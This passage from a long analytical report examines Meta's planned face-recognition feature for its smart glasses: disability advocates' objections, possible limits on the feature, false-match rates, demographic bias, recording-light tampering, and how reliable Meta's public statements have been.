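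Meta has not offered such an exception either. Under the plan in the Reality Labs memo, it would have released the feature to the general public after the conference for blind people. Starting with the people who would benefit most can be a sensible way to test a product, but it can also make the product harder to criticise. The memo's remark about distracted critics makes it easier to believe that Meta wanted to limit criticism, but it could have had both reasons, and the people who worked on the feature may have had different motives.

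There is also evidence that Meta's interest in blind users was more than a pretext. Three people told the Times that Zuckerberg had supported research into face recognition for people who are blind or have low vision, and the Messenger study came seven years before the memo.

### Disability advocates who object

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks Meta is exploiting disabled people. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens people with and without disabilities. Aboulafia compares Meta's use of accessibility to a Super Bowl advertisement in which the doorbell camera maker Ring promoted its product as a way to find lost puppies. In her view, an appealing use protects the product from criticism, and disabled people will get the blame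 when the product causes harm.

She accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful and that some already rely on face recognition in other tools. She objects to the breadth of Meta's plan, meaning the two galleries the Times described. She was writing in August and did not discuss the narrower version from Bosworth's interview, which is much closer to the tools she accepts. If Meta released that version and went no further, it would address part of her complaint.

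According to Aboulafia, the American Foundation for the Blind has said that the glasses are an accessibility tool "only by coincidence". This describes how the product came about and does not show that the foundation opposes face recognition. *Liberation, or lock-in?*, an essay on what it calls the disability innovation trap, is more cynical about Meta's motives. It argues that Meta emphasised accessibility when it announced its second generation of glasses because blind customers were the "only real, marketable success story" of the first.

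Perhaps her most important point is that disabled people are bystanders too. A blind person cannot see the recording light or notice that someone is wearing the glasses. Disabled people are also more likely than other people to experience stalking and violence from partners, so some of those the feature would help most would also be in the most danger if others misused it. A sound would warn blind bystanders, but Meta's warning system depends on people seeing a light.

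## Would limits on the feature protect strangers?

Limits on Name Tag would address some concerns better than others, although the April groups wrote that design changes, opt-outs and "incremental safeguards" could not resolve theirs. The feature could harm a stranger by telling the wearer his name, by scanning his face without his consent, or by misidentifying him. Some limits would prevent most of the naming, but none that Meta or the Times's sources have described would stop the scanning. The number of false matches depends heavily on how many faces the system searches.

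The table compares four limits. The Times reported that Meta was considering the first two. The code found in June matched faces on the phone. Requiring the recognised person to opt in would be stricter than anything Meta has proposed.

| Limit | Whom it protects | Whom it leaves exposed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts only | People with no connection to the wearer | Former partners, classmates, colleagues and other contacts | Meta treats one-way follows as contacts |
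| Public accounts only | People with a private account or none | Anyone who needs a public account, for example for work | Someone opens a public account with another person's photos |
| Opt-in by the person recognised | Everyone who has not agreed, from being named | Everyone in view, who still gets scanned | Partners or employers pressure people to agree |
| Matching on the phone | Bystanders, from a central record of who saw them | Whoever is in front of the wearer | The assistant sends the name to Meta to find out more |

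### Contacts only

If the glasses matched faces only against the wearer's contacts, they could not name a stranger on a train, except by mistake. Clinic patients and protesters would be much safer, because most people who want to expose them don't know them.

Abuse survivors would gain less, because an abuser is often a contact of the victim, such as a former partner, a relative or a classmate. His glasses could still pick her out in a crowd. Blocking him would remove her from his gallery if Meta then deleted her faceprint from his phone, but some survivors may be afraid of how an abuser would react. The version Bosworth described in July could be worse for her. Its gallery would consist of people the wearer had met, so blocking him on Instagram might not remove her from it.

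The protection for strangers also depends on what counts as a contact. Two people have to agree to become friends on Facebook, but anyone can follow a public Instagram account without asking. The option in the Times article, as the Oman Observer reprinted it, covered people a user knows "because they are connected on a Meta platform", which could mean only mutual friends or also accounts the user follows. If following were enough, a wearer could follow everyone he could find from a particular school or workplace, and the glasses would then recognise them. He still could not identify a random passenger, because he would not know which account to follow.

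### Public accounts only

This limit would protect strangers least. Musicians, hairdressers and local politicians would be among the most exposed, because they find customers or supporters through Instagram and can't easily make their accounts private. Everyone else could opt out of the gallery by going private, if they knew about it.

Even that might not protect someone with a private account, because she may appear in dozens of photos on her friends' public accounts. Whether the glasses could name her would depend on how Meta matched faces to accounts. If it chose the face that appeared most often in each account's photos, and a mother mainly posted pictures of her daughter, the glasses might identify the girl as her mother.

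Fake accounts would be a more serious problem. An abuser could open a public account in a woman's name and fill it with old photos of her. His glasses and everyone else's might then recognise her, even if she had deleted her own accounts to avoid him.

### Opt-in by the person recognised

If the glasses named only people who had opted in, nearly everyone else could stay anonymous by doing nothing. The letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts published dismisses "opt-out mechanisms" but does not discuss an opt-in, which is a much stronger protection.

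An opt-in would not prevent the scanning of strangers, because the software has to compute a person's faceprint before it can check whether they have signed up. EFF found that the system in Meta's app would do this to every new face in the wearer's line of sight. So the April groups would still be right that nobody could get everyone's consent to the scan.

Prompt deletion is about as important as the opt-in itself. A stranger would lose very little from the scan if the phone deleted his unmatched faceprint within a second and sent it nowhere. If the phone kept his face, as the code found in June would have done, the wearer might be able to identify him later, for instance after Meta had enlarged the gallery.

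Meta could also avoid many of the scans if the phones of people who had opted in broadcast a short-range signal and the glasses checked faces only when they detected one. The glasses would then scan nobody in a train carriage where no one had opted in, but if one passenger had, they would still need to scan the others to find her. The signal would also have to change constantly so that people couldn't use it to track her. Nothing suggests that Meta has considered this approach.

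An opt-in could also fail to reflect a free choice. A controlling partner could insist on it, an employer could require it of shop staff, or Meta could bury the request in a screen that people tap through. Someone might also enrol another person's face, though a check at sign-up would help prevent this. According to WIRED, the licence that Meta acquired for its prototype includes "liveness detection", which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photo or mask. With a good test, a stalker who had only photos of his victim could not sign her up.

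### Matching on the phone

If the matching happens on the phone, Meta does not have to learn whom the wearer has seen, and its records would not reveal this to anyone who obtained them through a hack or a court order. But the wearer still learns just as much, so on-phone matching does not protect a woman outside a clinic from being identified by him.

Even strangers' protection from Meta may be incomplete. If the phone recognised someone and the assistant then looked up information about her on Meta's servers, Meta would still learn of the encounter.

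The wearer can also alter a gallery more easily when it is on the phone, as one researcher showed by adding a face by hand. If the gallery were on a server, Meta could control what went into it.

Phone storage would tend to keep the gallery of faceprints small. Each faceprint in Meta's code was a list of 2,048 numbers, which takes up about 8 kilobytes in a common format that uses four bytes per number. A gallery of 500 contacts would take up about 4 megabytes, while one of 100 million people would need about 820 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold. Meta could avoid this limit by compressing the faceprints or by sending each phone only those of people likely to be nearby.

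### All four together

Meta could combine these limits so that the glasses recognised only mutual contacts who had opted in, matched faces on the phone and immediately deleted every other faceprint. The glasses would still scan strangers and occasionally misname one, but a wearer could not use them to find out who a stranger was. This would remove most of the danger that the April letter describes at greatest length, that a stalker or scammer could identify the person in the next seat.

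So the claim that no design could resolve the groups' concerns is too strong, unless they object to the scan itself or expect Meta to relax the limits later. The second worry is reasonable, because Meta can change all of these limits through remote software updates.

### How often the glasses would name the wrong person

A small gallery also produces fewer false matches. The following example is illustrative and does not describe the measured performance of Meta's system. It assumes that:

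- the software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons
- the wearer passes 1,000 people a day, none of whom are in the gallery
- the glasses check each of them once
- the comparisons are independent, and the error rate is the same for everyone.

If $F$ is the number of faces, $N$ the size of the gallery and $p$ the false match rate per comparison, the expected number of false matches is

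$$E = F \times N \times p$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, glasses that compared 1,000 faces a day with 500 contacts would produce 1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5 false matches a day, or one every two days. With a gallery of 100 million people, each face would produce about 100 false matches.

| Gallery | False match rate | False candidates per face | False candidates per day |
|---|---|---|---|
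| 500 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 200 billion | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The software would probably report only the closest candidate, so the wearer would hear one name rather than 100. If the stranger was not in the gallery, that name would always be wrong. To make as few errors with the large gallery as with the small one, the software would need a false match rate 200,000 times lower. A stricter threshold would lower the rate, but the software would also miss more correct matches.

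Patrick Grother works on face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In *Face Recognition* (2026), he does the same calculation for a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats, and gets five false matches a day. He notes that Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks a phone. But people unlocking a phone hold it in front of their faces, while smart glasses would often capture people from a distance or from the side. Grother warns that low-resolution images and turned heads both make false matches more likely.

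The best software may do better with large galleries than the formula predicts. Grother reports that with some algorithms, the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. He also tested ten algorithms on a gallery containing one 2004 portrait of himself and photos of 12 million other people. They found him from several other photos, including one with his head turned 90 degrees, but failed with others. The test involved only one man and photos he had chosen himself, but it suggests that a huge gallery is no longer much of a technical obstacle.

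The April letter calls the technology both "invasive" and "unreliable". Software that misnamed fewer strangers would be more reliable, but it would also be more invasive because it would correctly name more of them.

Wearers could also catch some mistakes themselves. If the glasses identified a stranger as the wearer's cousin, a sighted wearer could see that this was wrong. But Grother says that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. A wearer who searched public accounts would often be unable to tell that the glasses had matched a stranger to the wrong account, even after looking at the profile photo.

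### Error rates by race and sex

The example assumed the same error rate for everyone, which is usually false. The April groups cited a 2019 NIST study of 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, the first to examine demographic differences in searches of a gallery. According to Grother's summary, false matches were more common for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, but algorithms differed substantially.

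The same general pattern appears in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025). NIST lacks detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses region of birth instead. It compares men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. The algorithms search for each person's photo in a gallery of about 350,000 people. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false match. It then measures the other groups at the same threshold.

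The results vary widely. In one case NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high as for Eastern European women, which means a false match in about 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. But NIST also points to an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software had more people to confuse an East Asian woman with. Adjusting for this leaves a roughly 60-fold difference per comparison, if nearly all false matches occur within a group, as NIST finds. If that difference applied to a wearer whose 500 contacts were all East Asian women, a passing East Asian woman would have about a 3% chance of a false match, compared with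 0.05% in the example above.

Age makes a difference too. Grother reports that when a 2023 algorithm compared pairs of people from the same group, it wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these differences in false matches appear even in high-quality photos, and can arise because the training images included too few people from a group. A better camera would therefore not eliminate them. Poor photography mainly causes the opposite error, in which the software fails to recognise someone, for example because dark skin is underexposed. With Name Tag, that error would leave a bystander unnamed but make the feature less useful to a blind wearer.

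Developers can reduce the differences in error rates between groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matters. NIST also recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the highest error rate. That would protect the people whom the software confuses most often, but it would also cause more missed matches for everyone. No public test of Meta's model has been found, so how it compares with other models is unknown.

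Misidentification has already hurt people when others acted on false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators found more false matches in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. Someone wearing Meta's glasses has less power than a police officer or a security guard, but could still harass the wrong person or publish the wrong name.

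### The recording light

A good warning would at least let strangers object or walk away. But on most models, the white light that signals recording stays off when the assistant uses the camera to answer a question, and it might stay off for Name Tag too.

Some owners have disabled the recording light. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who did this for customers around the country. The March groups called the light "barely noticeable" and "easily disabled" in the letter that the Consumer Federation of America published.

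Meta has since made the recording light harder to disable. In July 2026, it announced that the camera would shut off if someone had tampered with the light, and that it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings for disabling the light and might ban or sue the sellers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. After the update, the glasses checked for a blocked light only at the start of a recording, so a wearer could begin filming and then cover it, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). Meta released a fix in August. Its head of wearables, Alex Himel, acknowledged that more updates would probably be necessary.

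*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Meta had turned off photos and video for thousands of users. Meta estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of glasses sold, which would be fewer than 12,000 of the roughly 12 million pairs sold by mid-2026. The estimate presumably excludes tampering Meta can't detect, but "easily disabled" is less accurate now than it was in March.

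Even a working light does little for people who don't notice or understand it, which is probably a bigger weakness than tampering. A sound would be harder to miss, but Meta argues that a shutter noise loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical on its glasses. Mark McCreary, a lawyer and security officer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the tampering update was a positive step but seemed at odds with reports that Meta's future super sensing glasses might not use the light at all.

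### What the Harvard demonstration proved

The April letter supports its claim that the danger is real by citing two Harvard students who used Ray-Ban Metas and PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway in 2024. Their demonstration is equally good evidence that the danger exists without Name Tag.

Meta responded at the time by citing the white light, according to the Oman Observer reprint. That was a weak answer, because the light would have shown the passengers only that someone was recording. None of the four limits would have stopped the students either, since they did not use Meta's software to recognise anyone. A stalker does not need the glasses, because he can upload a phone photo to a face search site.

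Abandoning Name Tag would not stop a determined person from identifying strangers, but building recognition into the glasses would change who does it and how often. At present, a person has to get a usable picture, submit it to a separate service and work through the results, or build a system that does this automatically. A stalker may well take the trouble, but someone merely curious about a fellow passenger usually won't. If the glasses showed the name immediately, many more people would probably check.

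The number of scans would also be far larger. If a tenth of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 each checked 1,000 faces a day, the total would be 700 million scans daily, and nearly all would be of people who had done nothing to attract interest.

PimEyes searches pictures on the open web, so it can find people who have never used Facebook or Instagram. Meta has data on a narrower range of people but knows much more about them, including who their friends are and what photos they have shared only privately. The April groups warned about combining face recognition with such data, though nobody has reported that Meta planned to show wearers anything private.

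The letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts published calls Name Tag and super sensing "a far bigger threat" than the students' project and says they would put "hundreds of millions of Americans" at risk. That is plausible if the glasses search every public account, but hard to defend for a version limited to contacts, because it could identify far fewer people than PimEyes already can.

Meta would also have more control over its own feature than over an improvised one. It could cap the number of searches, let people remove themselves from the gallery and cut off wearers who abused the feature. It can do much less about video that has already left the glasses. It could restrict live streaming to make projects like the students' harder, but a wearer could still save a video and search for the faces in it later.

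## Can Meta's assurances be relied on?

Limits on Name Tag would protect bystanders only if Meta kept to them. The company would decide who went into the gallery and how long a phone stored a stranger's face. Its statements about what customers can do with its products have mostly been accurate, but they have been a much poorer guide to what Meta was building, and none has ruled out face recognition in the glasses.

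### Facebook's photo tagging

For about ten years, Facebook compared faces in newly uploaded photos with stored faceprints and suggested whom to tag. Users in Illinois sued, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $650 million. A judge gave final approval in February 2021, according to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*. That November, Meta announced it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion faceprints. Texas sued over the same feature a few months later, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, as TechCentral.ie reports.

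The two settlements total $2.05 billion. They are not court findings that Facebook broke the law, but few companies would pay that much to end cases they expected to win easily. Both lawsuits accused Facebook of collecting data about people's faces without their permission. The coalition makes the same complaint on behalf of bystanders, who may never have had a Meta account.

In June 2026, EFF wrote that Meta had stopped using face recognition "only after it faced the legal and financial consequences". The timing fits the Illinois case but not the Texas one, which began after the shutdown. Facebook said it stopped because it wanted to find "the right balance" for a technology that raised privacy and legal concerns.

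The company did not promise to give up face recognition. It said in 2021 that it would keep exploring narrower uses, particularly ones that could run privately on a person's own device. NameTag matched faces on the wearer's phone, so Next Reality is right to see it as more a continuation of that plan than a sudden change of direction. Someone who had read only that Facebook was deleting a billion faceprints might well have expected the company to abandon the technology.

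### The FTC settlement and the privacy review

In 2019 Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion, a little under a month's revenue at the time, to settle a lawsuit over users' privacy that also covered its face recognition software. Facebook also agreed to review every new or modified product for privacy risks to users. That agreement matters more for Name Tag than any press statement because it binds the company and applies before a product goes on sale.

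In January 2025 Meta relaxed the review. According to the Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted, an internal post showed that privacy teams would have less influence over product releases and that reviews would have new time limits. Some employees who did this work asked whether Meta would still comply with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told them the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she said, referring to Zuckerberg.

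The Times had a recording of that meeting, so there is little doubt about what Millan said, but it is less clear what she meant. A company can push the bounds of an agreement without breaking it, and her opinion is not an FTC ruling. But Reality Labs makes the glasses, and four months later it produced the memo about launching Name Tag while critics were busy. The memo's reference to "safety and privacy risks" suggests that someone had considered them. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the feature went through the review, or whether the reviewers could have stopped it.

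The review also has a gap that predates 2025. As the Times describes it, Meta has to consider risks to its users, but a passenger whose face the glasses scan may not be a user. Reviewers could consider her interests anyway, but Meta's promise doesn't require them to.

### Contractors who watched the footage

Meta tells owners that their photos and videos stay private unless they choose to share them. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that if owners share something with Meta AI, contractors may sometimes review it to improve the product, after Meta has filtered it to protect privacy and remove identifying information.

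Early in 2026, Swedish journalists reported that some of those contractors had seen bathroom visits, sex and bank account details in videos from the glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s facial recognition smart glasses plan sees increasing opposition*. The contractors worked for a Meta subcontractor in Kenya, labelling what the videos showed so that AI models could learn from them. The March coalition cited the investigation in its letter and argued that face recognition would make such recordings far more dangerous.

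Meta had disclosed that contractors might look at shared material, so their reviewing it did not contradict what Meta told customers. What the material contained is harder to reconcile with the promise about filtering. A video that shows someone's bank details still contains identifying information, and blurring a face does not make a bathroom visit much less intimate. Some wearers may also not have realised that asking the assistant about what they were looking at counted as sharing it. Meta makes a similar promise about filtering for camera uses that do not trigger the recording light, so the material reviewers saw is fairly direct evidence of how much protection bystanders can expect from that promise.

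Several lawsuits followed. One complaint describes scenes "that no reasonable consumer would ever expect a stranger to watch". In September, The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reported that more than 70 people had sued, saying workers had seen intimate and sensitive images of them. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a case brought by dozens of consumers, who accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos to train its AI. They have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. In late October, two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into similar allegations, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

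No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show how little the available controls help anyone but the owner. A wearer, but not a bystander, can delete voice recordings and turn off cloud processing, which otherwise stores some photos and videos on Meta's servers for up to 30 days. Next Reality adds that deleting a recording does not undo what a model has already learned from it.

McCreary, the lawyer who called Meta's tampering update a positive step, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had at times been "a little fast and loose" with customers' personal information. He pointed out that over 90% of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which depends on knowing a lot about people. That gives Meta a reason to want the data, though it doesn't show that it planned to use Name Tag for advertising.

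### The code in the app

Core parts of NameTag had been in the Meta AI phone app since January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). The public learned of them only when WIRED published its findings on 4 June 2026.

The same day, a security researcher who writes as Buchodi published *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (2026), a technical analysis of the app's Android version. Buchodi used an ordinary account without access to the feature and found that the phone had downloaded three face recognition models from Meta, about 100 megabytes in all. The app also contained a database that linked faceprints to names, code for notifying the wearer of a match, and a "Connections" panel for users.

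Many apps can detect faces, often just to focus a camera, and Buchodi warns that such models alone are not evidence of recognition. The database is, because an app has no need for names and faceprints to focus a camera. It compared faceprints by the angle between them. NameTag scaled every faceprint to a length of 1, and for such lists the angle always gives the same nearest match as the straight-line distance:

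$$d(x, g_j)^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the new faceprint and that of person $j$, so a smaller angle means a smaller distance.

Buchodi then ran the software on a test image, a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault, by calling the app's own recognition code directly:

1. With an empty gallery, the software found the face, computed a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and found no match. It saved the cropped face and the faceprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending", and the phone displayed nothing.
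2. With one faceprint in the gallery, it found a match. The phone displayed the notification "Person recognized", followed by "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the software added nothing to the folder.

The saved files were unencrypted and survived a restart, though the phone's permissions kept other apps out of the folder. Buchodi observed that a face stored with its faceprint is what someone would collect to identify people later, once a name became available. A milder explanation is that the app would have asked the wearer after a party who the new faces were, which would fit the "Connections" wording in the May version. Either way, the phone would have kept people's faceprints without their consent.

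Buchodi acknowledged that the feature's screens did not appear on an ordinary account and that the screen the notification should have opened was missing from the app. The gallery was in a part of the app that Meta can fill remotely, but Buchodi did not see Meta send any profiles to it. The analysis does not show that the software ever ran on a customer's phone without a researcher's help.

EFF confirmed through static analysis, which means reading a program without running it, that the code was there. It described the code as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". Static analysis cannot establish that the code was active, and Buchodi could not demonstrate that either. EFF also wrote that Meta had deployed the code to millions of "always-on surveillance glasses", but the code was in a phone app, and the glasses on sale do not record all the time.

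A similar problem affects EFF's report that another researcher added a face to the database by hand and the glasses then detected it. If EFF means Buchodi's test, the glasses were not involved, because the photograph went straight into the software on the phone. The recognition software worked in either case, but it is less certain than EFF suggests that anyone outside Meta had seen it work through the glasses' camera.

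The app's 50 million downloads probably also overstate how many people could have used NameTag if Meta had switched it on. They include downloads by people who later deleted the app, and they are about four times the number of glasses sold by mid-2026, so many of those phones had no glasses to work with. The number of potential users was probably closer to the number of glasses owners.

In a new version of the app released on 5 June, Meta removed the face recognition libraries, the recognition process, the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for unrecognised faces. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, a few fragments remained, including a label in an internal menu and a link to a profile page that no longer existed.

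### Meta's defence

Ryan Daniels, a Meta spokesman, said the findings were "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He called the coverage "sensational" in a statement to the news site SFGATE. Bosworth called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". After the removal, Stone described the feature as "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision.

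Much of this is correct. No customer could use NameTag, and nobody has produced evidence that it identified any member of the public. Even a lawyer for EFF, Mario Trujillo, told SFGATE that biometric laws "aren't implicated at the moment", although he considered Meta's conduct "very ethically dubious". But "absolutely dishonest" is unfair to WIRED's central finding, because EFF checked the app and found the same code.

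The difficulty for Meta is how its statements over several months compare with what was in the app:

| When | What Meta said | What is now known |
|---|---|---|
| February | It was "still thinking through options" | Core parts of NameTag had been in the app since January |
| April | Competitors offered such a product, "we do not" | Meta did not offer it, but customers' phones had code for it |
| Early June, before WIRED published | "The feature does not exist" | The app could match a face to a name if someone triggered it by hand |
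| 5 June | "Nothing has shipped to consumers" | The code had reached consumers, though they could not use it |
| 8 June | The feature was "purely exploratory" | A version from May already had text written for users |

Each statement can be read as true. A company can think through its options while it builds one of them, and a product manager might reasonably say that a feature does not exist until customers can use it. "Nothing has shipped" is the hardest to defend, because it is true only if "nothing" means no usable feature. A reader of the February and April statements would not have guessed that parts of the system were already on people's phones. Meta could have disclosed this to the senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in March and asked for answers by 6 April about consent, biometric data and misuse.

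Meta's assurance that it was "not building a central face database" is harder to assess. The gallery Buchodi found was on the phone, which supports the claim. But if Meta meant to fill galleries remotely, it would need a source of faces and names, and its servers would be the obvious place to keep them. The phone might instead have built the gallery from people the wearer met. WIRED asked Meta whether it had already created the face profiles, how long the app would keep faces it did not recognise, and whether that data would ever go to Meta's servers. According to The Next Web, these were among ten questions Meta declined to answer before publication. EFF reports that Meta also would not say what it had done with any data from internal tests.

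### What the code shows about intent

Software companies often put unfinished features into their apps, keep them switched off and test them on employees. Some of these features never launch, so the presence of NameTag does not prove that Meta had decided to release it. Horne drew the same conclusion at the time.

It is still better evidence of intent than a laboratory prototype. Someone at Meta had written text for users, given the feature a friendlier name and designed a notification. Meta had also worked on the main model, which Buchodi matched to a published design called SFace. Meta's version was more than twice the size of the public one and produced much longer faceprints. Meta had sent the models to an ordinary account, although it could have sent them only to staff if it just wanted an internal test. Sending them more widely may have been carelessness.

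However, the missing profile screen and empty gallery suggest that the feature was not ready for release, though Meta could have been waiting until launch to fill the gallery.

The most likely explanation is that Meta was preparing a product that its leaders had not yet approved. This fits both the Times's sources, who expected a release as early as 2026, and Meta's claim that it had made no final decision. If so, the claim was true but not very reassuring, because Meta could keep making it until the day it approved a launch. The models were already on phones, so Meta might have needed little more than an update to launch the feature, which would have left the public almost no time to object.

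### Why Meta removed it

EFF announced the removal as a win. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) wrote that Meta had "quietly acquiesced in demands to reverse course", and they credited a public outcry in their headline. Meta has given no reason. The Next Web wrote in its headline that the company "denied the timing was related", but its article reports only that Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code and whether it had planned the change before the story.

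The letters are unlikely to have directly caused the code's removal. The code stayed in the app for 65 days after the March letter and 52 days after the April one, and Meta kept developing it, since the "Connections" text appeared in May. The code disappeared one day after WIRED's article. A company needs some time to remove a system like this and test what remains, but Meta had more than a day to prepare because WIRED had sent its questions before publishing. This makes it more plausible that the article prompted the update.

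The deletion may have been a planned clean-up, but that would be quite a coincidence. Meta would have had to write the text for users in May and then decide, for unrelated reasons, to delete the whole system in the first week of June.

Legal concerns may have contributed. The Massachusetts House unanimously passed a privacy bill in the same week, and Meta had already paid $2.05 billion over faceprints. Trujillo saw no liability while the feature was unavailable, but Meta's lawyers may have been more cautious. They would have had some reason to be, as two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued over the unreleased software in September, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

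The coalition may have helped indirectly. By June it had made Name Tag a familiar controversy, and groups such as EFF could check the code and respond within hours. But a reporter who had read the Times article might have looked inside the app even without the coalition's letter, so the campaign probably deserves at most part of the credit.

The victory was also limited. Crockford, of the ACLU of Massachusetts, said that removing the code did not undo the decision to ship it. EFF warned that deletion "does not equal a permanent change of heart" and said Meta would not disclose whether it planned to bring the system back. Meta can keep software it deletes from an app, and it could easily return the models to phones through its own delivery system, as it did the first time. Removing the code did not meet any of the April letter's six demands, none of which asked for code to be removed.

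### From July to December

A month after Stone's statement, Bosworth discussed the feature openly. In *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, Hutchinson (2026) reported Bosworth's account of what blind people and veterans with brain injuries had asked for. Bosworth's openness was an improvement on "the feature does not exist", and his description of a gallery limited to people the wearer had met is the most specific Meta has given. But he was speaking in an interview, so Meta could release a wider version without breaking any promise.

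Bosworth has been less receptive to complaints about the glasses in general. In a June question-and-answer session reported by Gizmodo, he recalled that phones with cameras had once been controversial too. In September he argued on Instagram that a relatively small number of "bad actors" should not shape the debate, and cited the recording light and anti-tampering measures. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera*, accepts that most owners probably do nothing objectionable but rejects the comparison with phones. People can see someone raise a phone and react, whereas glasses are convenient partly because they make recording harder to notice.

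Constantin also reports that a $2 sticker defeats the protection Meta had spent the year improving. That weakens one of Meta's more concrete assurances, that the camera will not record when the light is covered. Meta kept working on the problem over the summer, and its promises about the light look sincere, though it has not fully kept them. That is different from making a misleading statement about what it is building.

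In August a patent document revived the suspicion about Meta's plans. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a system that would identify the people in view and save a clip whenever one of them did something, such as picking up an object. It would then edit the clips into a highlight reel, for example of a dinner party. This would combine face recognition with something close to super sensing, and every guest would end up in a labelled recording.

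The application's publication date is weak evidence of what Meta was thinking in August. The US patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after the first filing, so Meta probably wrote this one in early 2025 or before. Meta was working out how to release Name Tag around that time. The application supports the view that Meta's interest went beyond helping blind people recognise their friends, but it doesn't show that the company returned to the idea after June.

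Meta neither launched the feature nor renounced it at its annual Connect event on 23 September, which would have been a natural occasion to do either. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists the products and prices Meta announced, and face recognition is not among them. Meta did announce Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first glasses without a camera, at $349. A third-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which keeps the camera, went on sale at $449.

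Glasses without a camera cannot scan anybody's face, so each person who chooses them over the camera model is one fewer wearer for bystanders to worry about. They may also appeal to people who want to avoid suspicion. But Meta sells them alongside the camera model, and selling them does not limit what that model might do later. Meta would have good reason to make them even if it had no interest in bystanders' privacy, because they have a lighter frame and longer battery life.

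In Meta's favour, the same page reports that all five products announced at Connect since 2023 with a price and a date had shipped on time. Meta seems to keep specific promises that it has a commercial reason to keep. On Name Tag, it has promised "a thoughtful approach" and "full transparency", with no date and no terms that anyone could check.

Shortly before the event, Zuckerberg told the journalist Joanna Stern that he did not think AI companies needed "industrywide coordination" on safety, and that each could take the time it needed when it saw problems. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, summed this up as letting every company police itself. Zuckerberg was talking about AI in general, not the glasses, but Meta has treated Name Tag in much the same way. He also expects most people eventually to wear smart glasses with an AI agent that sees and hears what they do.

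Meta's firmest recent assurance is in its policy on testing prototypes, which says it does not use photos and videos from product tests for face recognition. Next Reality notes that this is more explicit than Meta's position in June, but is not a permanent commitment to keep face recognition out of the glasses. The assurance is also difficult to verify. Researchers could contradict Meta in June because the code was on phones they owned. They cannot access Meta's test recordings, and they could not inspect the face matching if a future version did it on Meta's servers.

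By early December 2026, Meta had neither released Name Tag nor ruled it out, and some governments were unwilling to wait for its decision. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain had called for a common European position on smart glasses, citing face recognition among the risks. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, replied that the glasses had to comply with EU law even if they might benefit medicine and disabled people. She was confident that the existing rules were adequate.

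## Should the law decide, and what does it require now?

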